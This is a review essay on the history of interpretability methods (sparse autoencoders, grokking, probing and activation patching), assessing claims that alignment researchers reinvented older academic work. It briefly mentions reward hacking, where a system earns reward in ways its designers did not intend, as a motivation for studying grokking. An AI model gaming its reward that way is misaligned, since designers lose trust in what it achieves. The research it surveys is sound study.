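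| Size of activation vector | 768 | mainly 512 or 1,024 | 512 |
| Layers per dictionary | all 12 | one | one |
| Training vectors | 40 million (200,000 batches of 200) | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |
| Intervention on the model | none | copied feature activations between sentences | removed features or fixed them at high values |

The 2021 study and the first of the 2023 papers were similar in scale, with about the same amount of data, but the 2023 papers include more checks of their findings.

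Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 write a description of each feature from passages that activated it. A second model used the description to predict the feature's activations on other passages, and the feature's score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. Their features scored higher than individual neurons, random directions, and two standard ways of choosing new axes for data, principal component analysis and independent component analysis. The advantage was large in early layers, but independent component analysis did about as well in layer 4 of the smaller model, and in the final layer their features scored little better than any alternative.

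They also tested whether the model used the features. Given "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", a language model should continue with "Bob". The researchers ran the model on a version with Vanessa in Bob's place, then copied feature activations from that run into the original one until the predictions resembled those from the Vanessa version. This took fewer and smaller changes with their features than with principal components, and a dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty didn't show this advantage.

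Their results give less support to superposition than the paper's framing suggests. Dictionaries with fewer features than dimensions scored as well for interpretability as larger ones, so finding interpretable features doesn't show that a model stores more features than it has dimensions. The autoencoders also lost information. Replacing one layer's activations with the reconstruction raised the smaller model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, from 25 to 40.

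Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on a layer of 512 neurons. One member of the team scored features and neurons without knowing which was which. The samples covered weak activations as well as strong ones, because a neuron's strongest examples alone can make it seem to respond to a single thing. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons.

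One feature responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13 percent of the training text but 81 percent of the text that activated the feature. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. No single neuron behaved similarly. Larger dictionaries split features into more specific ones. One feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, became three when the dictionary grew from 512 features to 4,096. This splitting makes it doubtful that there is a correct number of features.

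As a control, the team shuffled the model's weights and trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model. Human ratings were higher for the real model's features, but the median automated score was higher for the shuffled model's, because many of them responded to a single word fragment, which made them easy to describe. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount that language researchers met this problem in 2018 and 2019, when badly designed probes seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones.

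### Who cited the older work

Bricken and colleagues wrote that their decomposition "is not new" and described the problem as mathematically identical to dictionary learning. In their related-work section, they credited Faruqui, Arora, Subramanian, Zhang, Panigrahi and Yun, and they credited Sharkey's group with settling on sparse autoencoders first. They also thanked Olshausen for comments.

"Towards Monosemanticity" gives a reason for preferring the autoencoder to older algorithms, some of which the team had tried. A powerful algorithm might recover features from the activations that the model itself cannot read, whereas an autoencoder's encoder resembles a layer of the model and should be about equally capable. The argument is plausible, and it is specific to interpretability, since Olshausen and Field were not trying to find out what a later layer of a network could read.

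Cunningham and colleagues cite Olshausen and Field's work from 1997 and 2004 and call their own approach similar to Yun's. They cite none of the studies of word embeddings, though Yun's introduction lists three. The omission is small, and they don't claim to have invented the method.

Yun and colleagues write that the dictionary typically has more factors than dimensions, but Bricken and colleagues describe Yun's 2021 dictionary as having fewer. If Bricken and colleagues are right, Yun's group applied dictionary learning to a transformer without looking for superposition in Anthropic's sense. The Anthropic team considered the larger dictionary a major difference because it turns the task into a compressed sensing problem.

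### Comparisons with simpler methods

The 2023 papers mostly evaluated whether features were interpretable, comparing them with other ways of dividing up a model's activations. They didn't test whether sparse autoencoders outperformed standard tools on practical tasks. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) notes that a few later papers reported practical successes, such as removing bias from a classifier. But each studied a single example in detail, the baselines varied in rigor, and hardly anyone published negative results.

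Kantamneni's group tested sparse autoencoders on probing, which means training a classifier to answer a question about a text from a language model's activations. They used 113 datasets, each built around one yes-or-no question, and chose four conditions in which they expected readable features to help: little training data, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and a shift between training and test data. The main baseline was logistic regression, a decades-old method of fitting a linear classifier, applied directly to the activations. Averaged over datasets, it performed better than the sparse autoencoder method in all four conditions.

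*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that adding sparse autoencoders to a combination of other methods brought no consistent gain, although they did best on some individual datasets. Simple baselines also matched them at finding spurious correlations and spotting poor-quality datasets, two uses that had looked promising. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a LessWrong post about the project, the researchers, who had wanted sparse autoencoders to win, say they were "initially tricked by promising results" several times, and that the improvements disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

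*AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) compared methods for detecting a concept from the activations of Google's Gemma 2 models and for steering the models, which means making them bring a given concept into their answers. For steering, asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, and fine-tuning the model came second. For detection, one of the best methods was to subtract the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive on either task.

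Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion when they tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. A linear probe on the raw activations did this well with little compute. Classifiers that used about 20 autoencoder features could fit the training data but performed worse on unfamiliar prompts. The team announced in 2025 that it was giving fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority for the time being.

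Neel Nanda, who co-wrote that account, had replicated Anthropic's main results on another one-layer model in 2023, so the verdict came from within the field. The team published informally because it didn't think the material would make a good paper. Critics blame the forums' informality for missing citations, but in this case it made a disappointing result easier to publish.

### Replies and the position in 2026

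Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underrated sparse autoencoders. They used a supervised procedure to choose and label features, and steering then performed nearly as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. This suggests that much of the earlier failure came from picking the wrong features or describing them badly. But LoRA was not the best method in AxBench, and part of the appeal of sparse autoencoders was that they were supposed to work without the labels this procedure needs.

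Doubts have also grown about whether the features are the ones the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from known features, much as in the toy model. In the ICML 2026 version, three of the four modern designs tested recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, though their reconstructions explained about 71 percent of the variation in the data. Cunningham and colleagues had cited theory and experiments showing that this kind of training can recover the true features, but evidently it can also reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong ones.

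The best defense of sparse autoencoders is that they are especially good at finding concepts nobody had thought of. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue this in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2026), while accepting that the method may be worse for acting on concepts researchers already have in mind. The negative results hardly test this defense, because the experimenters in AxBench and the probing study named the concept at the start. Yun's group had made a similar argument for dictionary learning in 2021.

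Researchers still use the method. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey from October 2026, separates the questions of whether the method recovers true features, whether it produces readable ones and whether it is useful. The survey cites attempts to make models forget dangerous knowledge, refuse harmful requests and retrieve documents.

### Old methods and untested rivals

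Citing dictionary learning more thoroughly would not have revealed the weaknesses in sparse autoencoders that emerged in 2025. Faruqui and Subramanian showed that sparse codes can make word vectors readable, which was, if anything, a reason to pursue the 2023 project. The methods that outperformed sparse autoencoders were logistic regression, averages and prompting, which did not come from dictionary learning.

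The literature on probing was more relevant. Language researchers had already criticized one another for testing probes without proper baselines, and Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that sparse autoencoders face several of the same objections, including the need to check by intervention that a model uses what the method finds. Both 2023 papers made such checks, but neither compared autoencoders with other methods on a practical task, and most later papers didn't either. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* criticizes researchers for usually judging autoencoders by proxies such as reconstruction error. The field therefore spent perhaps a year and a half relying on measures that were poor guides to usefulness.

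The critics are right that the ideas are the same. Sparse autoencoders are a form of dictionary learning, and the alignment researchers said so. Olshausen and Field's work preceded theirs by 27 years, Subramanian's group had applied sparse autoencoders to word vectors by 2018, and Yun's group had applied dictionary learning to transformers by 2021. Anthropic cited earlier work thoroughly, while Cunningham's group cited the closest precedent but omitted the word-vector studies.

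The 2023 papers added interventions that linked features to a model's behavior, along with human ratings across the full range of activations and a control with shuffled weights. Anthropic also trained on 200 times as much data as Yun's group and found that features keep splitting as the dictionary grows. The charge of reinvention is wrong about both papers, but the complaint about missing comparisons is fair for much of the research that built on them.

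## Grokking and earlier findings of delayed generalization

A neural network sometimes fits its training data perfectly, keeps failing on new examples for a long time, and then starts getting nearly all of them right. Researchers call this grokking, after a verb for deep understanding that Robert Heinlein invented in the novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*. Critics who consider the word a new name for an old idea point to earlier reports of delayed generalization.

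*Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term at an ICLR workshop on mathematical reasoning, not on the alignment forums. All five authors listed OpenAI as their affiliation, and they wanted to study how networks generalize. If the term renamed an old idea, the alignment researchers who later took up the subject were not responsible. The origin of the name doesn't settle how much of the finding was already known.

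### Completing a table

In the longer version of the paper, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) describe training small transformers on tables of binary operations, rules that combine two items into a third. The network sees some entries of the table and has to fill in the rest, as in a Sudoku. Each number appears as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4.

"Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" uses division modulo 97 as its main example. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around after reaching a limit. Modulo 7, 5 × 2 = 10 wraps around to 3, so 3 divided by 5 is 2. The division table for 97 has 97 × 96 = 9,312 entries, because one can't divide by zero, and the network trained on half of them. Its training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Its test accuracy hardly improved until step 100,000 and came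 close to perfect only around step 1,000,000.

The delay depended on how much of the table was used for training. For a table of ways to reorder five objects, the researchers measured the median time to reach 99 percent test accuracy. When around 25 to 30 percent of the table was used for training, removing one percentage point of the data increased that time by 40 to 50 percent. At that rate, going from 30 to 25 percent would make training take five to eight times as long to reach the same accuracy. With much larger shares, training and test accuracy rose almost together. For one complicated polynomial, the network did not generalize within 100,000 steps, even when trained on 95 percent of the table.

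The researchers also tried different training methods. The most effective was weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. It more than halved the data the network needed, compared with most of the alternatives. They turned it off for the million-step run to show how late generalization can begin, so their best-known graph shows an extreme case.

### Which precursors had the same signature?

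The paper's 21 references include work on double descent, on networks that memorize random labels, and on flat minima, which are solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. It doesn't cite older work on the physics of learning or two papers from 2017 that recommended training longer.

To count as the same finding, an earlier result should show a perfect fit to the training data, then a long period of further training with poor test performance, then a large improvement. The closest match for the sudden improvement comes from statistical physics. In 1990 Géza Györgyi analyzed a perceptron (a single artificial neuron) that had weights of only +1 or −1 and learned to imitate another of the same kind. For very large perceptrons, the error drops abruptly to zero at about 1.245 examples per weight. Sebastian Seung, Haim Sompolinsky and Naftali Tishby extended this kind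 of analysis in 1992.

These physicists varied the amount of data, whereas grokking happens as training continues on fixed data. Their abrupt change was also a special case. Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022) point out in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent* that the theory predicted a gradual decline in error for perceptrons with ordinary, continuous weights. The physicists' work does bear on how grokking depends on the amount of data. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) describes the training time needed to generalize as growing without limit when the training set shrinks toward a critical size, the sort of threshold a physicist would have expected.

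Learning plateaus, periods when a network's loss barely changes before falling again, were familiar long before 2021, but on a plateau the network usually does badly on its training data too. Power and colleagues discuss a 2015 paper by Arvind Neelakantan and coauthors with a "grok-like" learning curve, but distinguish it from grokking because the delay came from difficulty optimizing the network.

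*Train longer, generalize better* (Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry, 2017) came closer to grokking. Practitioners usually lowered the learning rate once error on held-out data stopped improving, because they feared overfitting. Hoffer and his coauthors kept the rate high while training error continued to fall and held-out error stayed flat. When they lowered the rate, held-out error dropped sharply and the final network was better. As in grokking, the network had evidently been changing in useful ways while held-out error was flat. Unlike in grokking, it had not yet fitted its training data, and the sharp drop followed the change in learning rate.

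Power's group took epoch-wise double descent, which Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues reported in 2019, most seriously as a precedent. As training continues, test error can fall, rise and then fall again, especially if some training labels are wrong. It peaks at about the point where the network becomes able to fit all its training data. In the division example, too, test loss rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 and then fell. Power and colleagues thought grokking and double descent might be distinct, because in some of their runs the second fall came tens of thousands of passes through the data after training loss had become very small, and test accuracy didn't get worse in between.

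### The slow search for the widest margin

The strongest candidate from learning theory is *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017), which studies a much simpler model, a classifier that separates two groups of points with a straight boundary. Usually many boundaries classify every training point correctly. The maximum-margin boundary is the one farthest from the nearest points.

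The standard loss for this problem, the logistic loss, never quite reaches zero. Once every point is on the correct side, gradient descent can always lower the loss further by making the weights larger. The loss on each point shrinks exponentially as the point's score grows, so before long nearly all of the remaining loss comes from the points nearest the boundary. Further training therefore turns the boundary away from those points. Soudry and his coauthors proved that the weights after t steps are

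w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset. As log t grows, the first term dominates, and the gap between the classifier's direction and the best one shrinks in proportion to 1/log t.

This is extremely slow. Suppose the gap is C/log t for some constant C. Halving the gap reached at step 1,000 requires doubling log t, which takes until step 1,000,000 because 2 × log 1,000 = log 1,000,000. Halving it again takes until step 1,000,000,000,000. Meanwhile, the training loss falls in proportion to 1/t, so training looks finished long before the boundary has settled. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) explains that the boundary keeps changing long after training error reaches zero, and the classifier's performance on new data changes with it. It also shows that convergence is much faster if the steps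 get larger as the gradient shrinks.

The resemblance to the division experiment is superficial, although both involve a thousandfold delay. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier that, after 400 passes through the data, misclassified 0.07 percent of the training images and 9.1 percent of the held-out images. After 2,000 passes, it fit the training set perfectly and its held-out error was 8.92 percent. Another 2,000 passes lowered that error by 0.02 percentage points, to 8.9 percent. The theorem explains why test accuracy may rise slowly after a perfect fit, but it doesn't predict a jump from chance to near-perfect accuracy.

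Soudry's group said their study was perhaps most similar to research on boosting, a method that builds a classifier by adding up many simple ones. In 1998 Robert Schapire and colleagues reported a boosted letter recognizer that classified all its training examples correctly after five rounds. Its test error then fell from 8.4 percent to 3.1 percent after 1,000 rounds, which they attributed to the growth of the margin. This large gain after a perfect fit was reported 23 years before grokking had a name, although each round of boosting adds a new component to the classifier, and this one already recognized most letters correctly after five rounds.

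| Finding | What increases | Perfect training fit first? | Later change in test performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron theory, 1990–92 | number of examples | yes | sudden drop to zero error |
| Learning plateaus | training time | no | improves along with training performance |
| Boosting, 1998 | number of components | yes | several percentage points, gradually |
| Longer training at a high rate, 2017 | training time | no | sharp gain when the rate falls |
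| Maximum-margin theory, 2017 | training time | yes | slow drift |
| Epoch-wise double descent, 2019 | training time | at about the peak in test error | error rises, then falls again |
| Grokking, 2021 | training time | yes | from chance to nearly perfect |

Researchers who know this literature have generally dated the effect to Power's group. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) builds directly on Soudry's theorem, yet credits Power's group with first observing that networks can fit their training data long before they generalize. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2025) notes that people had noticed double descent before it was named, but makes no such remark when introducing grokking. This is modest evidence that Power's group was first, because authors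 often cite the paper that named an effect without looking for earlier sightings.

### Addition on a circle

Grokking interested alignment researchers because it was a small, repeatable example of an ability appearing suddenly. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) cited other researchers' finding that reward hacking, in which a system earns reward in ways its designers didn't intend, could appear abruptly as models grew. They hoped that understanding a network's internal workings would make such jumps easier to predict.

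"Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability" describes a one-layer transformer trained with weight decay to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon fitted the training pairs, but its test accuracy rose to nearly 100 percent only after about 10,000 passes through them. The researchers then worked out how the trained network did the addition.

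It uses rotations. On a clock face, where addition is modulo 12, 9 + 5 = 2. The 9 corresponds to a turn of 270 degrees and the 5 to a turn of 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. The network represents each number by the sine and cosine of its angle, and combines two numbers with the identity

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

and the matching one for sines. It then gives each possible answer a score equal to the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum.

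A single circle does not separate the answers well. On the clock, the correct answer scores 1, but its neighbors score cos 30° = 0.87. On a second circle, where each number advances by 150 degrees instead of 30, the correct answer still scores 1, but its neighbors score cos 150° = −0.87. Adding the scores from both circles gives 2 for the correct answer, 0 for its neighbors and at most 1 for any other number.

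With 113 numbers the problem is worse, since on any one circle some wrong answer scores 0.998. The transformer used five circles, and the wrong answers closest to the correct one differ from circle to circle. Its score for answer c is approximately

Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where k takes five values, called the key frequencies, and αₖ is the weight given to each. The technique of breaking a pattern into waves of different frequencies is Fourier analysis, so Nanda's group called the algorithm Fourier multiplication.

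The formula accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the network's scores, and replacing those scores with the formula's lowered test loss. Removing the key frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, but removing the other 95 percent slightly improved it. Power and colleagues had already noticed that the weights for modular addition formed a circular pattern. Nanda's group explained the pattern's function and checked the explanation by intervening on the network.

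They then used the key frequencies to follow the network through training with two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the key frequencies remain, and it shows how well the general algorithm works by itself. Excluded loss is the loss with the key frequencies removed, and it shows how well the network does without that algorithm. Both measures changed steadily before test accuracy jumped. The network first memorized its training pairs, then gradually built the circle algorithm while still holding the memorized answers. Finally, weight decay removed the memorized answers. Test accuracy jumped only during this last stage because until then, as *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains, interference from the memorized answers badly hampered the general algorithm.

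This changed how researchers understood grokking. A network that appeared to make no progress for thousands of steps had been improving steadily, but the improvement didn't show up in test accuracy. However, the measures depend on knowing which frequencies the finished network will use, so they explained this jump after the fact. Nanda's group credited the term "progress measure" to work by Boaz Barak and colleagues.

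Their account is also incomplete. They found no grokking without regularization, a general term for methods like weight decay that discourage complicated solutions, but the million-step run at OpenAI had no weight decay, so cleanup by weight decay can't be the only cause of late generalization. Not all networks learn modular addition in the same way, either. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts findings that simple networks without attention used about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, that transformers used far fewer, and that some training settings led to qualitatively different mechanisms.

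### Connections to older theory

Other researchers looked for models simple enough to solve exactly. The simplest one that Žunkovič and Ilievski studied has a single adjustable number, a threshold b. Inputs above b count as positive and inputs below it as negative. True positives are always greater than some small value ε, and true negatives are always less than −ε. Without regularization, training moves the threshold toward the average of the training inputs, x̄:

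b(t) = x̄ + (b(0) − x̄)e⁻ᵗ.

Suppose ε is 0.1, the threshold b starts at 1, the smallest positive training input is 0.3 and x̄ is 0.099. The training fit becomes perfect when b falls below 0.3, at t = 1.5. The threshold still misclassifies any new positive input between 0.1 and b, and it doesn't drop below 0.1 until t = 6.8. The delay is long because the threshold slows down as it approaches x̄, which is only just below 0.1. If x̄ were 0.101, test error would never reach zero. More training examples usually bring x̄ closer to 0, so test error is more likely to reach zero.

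This reproduces the order of events in grokking with only a perceptron, and shows why data matter. But the perceptron never generalizes as badly as the OpenAI transformer. With the paper's exponentially distributed inputs, its test error is only about 9 percent when it first fits the training data perfectly.

Another explanation uses a distinction between "lazy" and "rich" training that theorists had drawn before 2021. In lazy training, the weights barely move and the network fits the data with the features it started with, while in rich training it learns new features. Tanishq Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a network groks when it first fits the training data lazily and only later learns features that generalize. This fits an earlier result. *Omnigrok* (2022) reports grokking on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, though the effect was weaker there and required starting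 the networks with unusually large weights, which is a well-known way to produce lazy training.

Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that grokking occurs in ridge regression, a method of fitting a linear formula while keeping its weights small. They showed that the model overfits early, generalizes poorly for a long time and eventually reaches arbitrarily low generalization error. They also bounded the delay in terms of the training settings, and found that changing those settings could lengthen or remove it. They concluded that grokking results from particular training conditions, not from a built-in flaw of deep learning.

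Vedantam and colleagues obtained a delay by adding a bias b to the kind of classifier Soudry's group had studied. If one class has more points near the boundary than the other, training makes the bias nonzero, which moves the boundary off-center by |b| divided by the length of the weight vector. The bias levels off while the weights keep growing in proportion to log t, so this distance shrinks at the same 1/log t rate as before. Test accuracy can first get worse and then slowly recover, even without weight decay. The 2017 theorem thus contained the mechanism for a delay, but someone still had to find the kind of data that would make it visible in test accuracy.

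Physicists also returned to the subject. Researchers often call grokking a phase transition, like water freezing, but a steep curve from one network doesn't establish that. Bi, Zhang and colleagues applied a standard check from physics in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026). A true transition keeps getting sharper as the system grows, whereas an ordinary smooth change eventually stops sharpening. They used modular addition and treated the modulus as the size of the system.

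They first trained transformers with 13 prime moduli, 10 training shares and 50 random starts for each combination. The networks' internal activations became organized at a training share of about 39 percent, and the change sharpened as the modulus grew. A closer look at six moduli, some of them larger, put the threshold at about 42 percent and strongly favored a formula for a true transition over one for a smooth change. It did not settle whether the transition was abrupt, as in Györgyi's perceptron, or continuous. Because the study compared networks late in training across different training shares, it connects grokking to older physics research on how much data a learner needs, but it tells us less about why a given network takes so long to generalize.

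Researchers still disagree about what causes the delay. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (March 2026) called it an unresolved question. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (October 2026) warns that similar learning curves can have different causes, because fitting the data, learning a useful feature and reaching high test accuracy are separate events. If so, looking for a single precursor may be a mistake, and the older results could each describe the cause of some delays.

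### The objection to treating grokking as a separate puzzle

Jeffares and van der Schaar think researchers have given grokking the wrong kind of attention. They argue that it occurs mainly on small artificial datasets, that attempts to observe it in realistic settings have failed, and that researchers have had to inflate the initial weights to produce it on other kinds of data. They conclude that an explanation that applies only to grokking may be worth little more than the solution to a puzzle, and they would rather use such oddities to test general theories of deep learning.

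Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), by contrast, claim in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* that grokking is common, and they report it in ordinary image classifiers. However, they use the word more broadly than Power does, to include delayed robustness, in which a network becomes resistant to adversarial examples long after it has fitted its training data or learned to classify normal images. Part of the disagreement is therefore about the definition of grokking, which Jeffares and van der Schaar admit is not strict.

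Jeffares and van der Schaar's objection helps explain how a new name can do harm, though it isn't an accusation of renaming. A catchy term makes an effect look like a separate subject, and people invent explanations for it without asking which existing theory already covers it. Jeffares and van der Schaar cite Nanda's work as an example of the opposite approach because it offers a general lesson about finding better measures of progress during training.

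### How old was the discovery?

"Delayed generalization" is a broader term than grokking and covers both the slow improvement in Soudry's classifiers and the jump in the division experiment. If critics mean that test performance can improve after a perfect training fit, they are right that this was already known, from boosting by 1998 and from gradient descent by 2017. But none of the earlier candidates combined a perfect training fit, a long period of chance-level test accuracy and a late rise to near-perfect test accuracy while the data and the model stayed fixed.

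Power and colleagues cited double descent and explained how their result differed from it. Their most serious omission was Soudry's paper, which offered a reason to keep training after the training error reached zero. Omitting Györgyi and Seung is easier to excuse, since their theory was about how much data a learner needs. Power's group did not claim that late improvement was new. The group wrote that practitioners were used to small gains of this kind, but that the effect on its tables was far more pronounced.

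"Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" contributed a dramatic experiment that anyone could repeat on a single graphics card. The alignment researchers in Nanda's group cited the paper for the effect and adopted the name "grokking". They also worked out the network's algorithm from its weights and found evidence that it had been forming long before test accuracy improved.

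## Probing, activation patching and steering vectors

Academics accused alignment researchers of reinvention most openly over three tools for studying language models. A probe tests what information a network's activations hold. Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to find out what effects they have. Researchers add a steering vector to a model's activations to change its output. Academics had published a version of each tool before it became popular among alignment researchers.

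Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the dispute to a historical accident: a second community moved into language research without getting to know the researchers already there. Many of its members were new to machine learning, and the training program MATS has been a main way into the field for them since 2021. In Saphra and Wiegreffe's view, the newcomers reinvented methods and repeated old arguments, such as whether a correlation between activations and behavior explains anything.

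### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

The newcomers called their work mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that people use "mechanistic" in four ways, and whether two rather similar methods count as mechanistic depends on which meaning is used.

| Research is mechanistic if it | Belinkov's probes, 2017 | The logit lens, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| finds causes inside a network that explain its output | no | no |
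| examines a network's internals in any way | yes | yes |
| comes from the mechanistic interpretability community | no | yes |
| is interpretability research of any kind | yes | yes |

Yonatan Belinkov's group trained probes on translation systems to find out what the systems had learned about grammar. The logit lens, introduced by a LessWrong author called nostalgebraist, applies a model's final step to activations from earlier layers to show which word the model would predict if it stopped there. Saphra and Wiegreffe count the logit lens as a kind of probing, and in the table the two methods differ only by research community. Jacob Andreas wrote in 2024 that the difference seemed to be "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network".

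The causal meaning is the oldest. Some researchers want to narrow it further by requiring an explanation to trace the complete path from a model's input to its output. This requirement would exclude most of the early work by the community that popularized the term.

### The complaints and their targets

Most of the public complaints that Saphra and Wiegreffe collected, at least as they quote them, don't identify a paper.

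| Critic | Complaint | Target | Earlier work mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yonatan Belinkov, 2023 | ignores existing research | a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others | the previous five years of work |
| Jacob Andreas, 2023 | reinvents probing | not named | probing in general |
| Yoav Artzi, 2023 | reports an ability that isn't new | not named | a 2014 paper by Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg |
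| Shauli Ravfogel, 2023 | repeats published claims | an unnamed post that used an autoencoder | not named |
| Michael Saxon, 2023 | ignores ACL papers | many people who study language models | ACL papers in general |
| "typedfemale", 2023 | neglects relevant mathematics | Anthropic | compressed sensing and frames |
| Tim Davidson, 2024 | rediscovers known geometry | the mechanistic interpretability community | one researcher's work |

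Belinkov criticized *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023). Ravfogel suspected that many of the findings in the post he criticized didn't need an autoencoder, and said its failure to mention earlier work was "not atypical". The complaint about Anthropic is the least fair, because the company's toy-model paper had used compressed sensing the year before to put a limit on how much superposition is possible.

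Saxon also blamed ACL, whose rules made it harder for junior researchers to publicize papers before review. Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that these rules, which ACL has since changed, discouraged the newcomers from submitting there.

Remarks this vague are hard to confirm or refute. The histories of the three methods are better evidence.

### Early probes

A linear probe computes

p = σ(θ · h + b),

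where h is an activation vector, θ is a direction, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents plural nouns. She records the model's activations on many labeled words, then adjusts θ and b until p is near 1 for plurals and near 0 for everything else. The model itself doesn't change. If the probe also works on new words, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to read.

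Academics gave this method several names when they introduced it. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio wrote about "classifier probes" in 2016, Yossi Adi's group used the term "auxiliary prediction tasks", and Dieuwke Hupkes's group used "diagnostic classifiers". Alignment researchers are evidently not the only ones who invent new terms for methods that neighboring groups already use.

Critics within the field soon found problems with probing. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control in which they gave each word an arbitrary label and trained a probe to predict it. If a probe scores 97 percent on parts of speech and 95 percent on arbitrary labels, its high score mostly reflects its ability to memorize words. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested whether a model used the information a probe could read. They removed that information from the activations and measured how much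 the model's predictions changed. They found that a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model relied on the information.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a probe without telling it any correct answers. They wanted a method that could still work when people can't check what a model says. Contrast-consistent search, as they called it, answers each question both ways ("Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No") and records the model's activations on each version. The linear formula above then gives a probability that each version is true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimizes the average of

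(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. This would allow both to be 0.5, so the second term pushes one toward 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. To answer the question, the probe averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives a probability of 0.85 for "Yes" in the first case.

A probe that only detected the word "Yes" would also have a loss of 0. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from the activation of each one, and did the same for the "No" versions. A probe that gets every answer backwards also has a loss of 0. In their tests they used either the probe's answers or the reverse, whichever was more accurate, though they described how one might choose between the two without labels.

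Contrast-consistent search averaged 71.2 percent accuracy across five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly, with a correction for bias toward one answer, gave 67.2 percent, and an ordinary probe trained on correct answers gave 83.7 percent. The researchers also put absurd answers at the start of the prompt, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. One model's direct accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while contrast-consistent search stayed about as accurate as before. But putting correct answers at the start of the prompt lowered direct accuracy by about as much, so the model may not have been imitating the false ones.

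In 2023, Stephen Casper objected to the method's name and the citations, though he called both points nitpicks. He thought "contrastive probing" would be a better name and pointed to earlier probes trained without labels, including one from 2021. He also preferred "self-supervised" to "unsupervised" because the method needs pairs of true and false statements.

Casper is right about the citations, since Burns and colleagues call their classifier a "lightweight probe" but cite no paper on probing. Inexperience with language research can't fully explain the omission, because one of the four authors was Dan Klein, a prominent language researcher at Berkeley. The objection to "unsupervised" is weaker. A program can write both answers to every question without anyone having to know which is true, and that was the property the researchers cared about.

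Later papers made the connection, and Casper's preferred classification became normal within two years. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) cites Alain and Bengio alongside several forum posts about the method. It also shows that many features besides truth satisfy the loss, so the probe may find whichever one is most prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which tries to reduce that problem, describes contrast-consistent search as training a linear probe.

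### Activation patching

Probes show what information is present in a model, while patching tests how that information affects the model's output. In 2020 Jesse Vig and colleagues used patching to study gender bias in language models. For example, after "The nurse said that", a model might assign "he" a quarter of the probability it assigns "she", a ratio of 0.25. After "The man said that", the ratio would be far higher. The researchers copy one neuron's activation from the "man" run into the "nurse" run. If the ratio rises to 0.5, changing that neuron alone has doubled it. They found that a small part of the network accounted for most of the effect.

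They called this causal mediation analysis, a term from statistics for estimating how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. The same year, Atticus Geiger and colleagues presented "interchange interventions" at BlackboxNLP. They studied a model that judges whether one sentence implies another, and swapped activations between sentences to test whether it handles word meanings and negation as separate steps.

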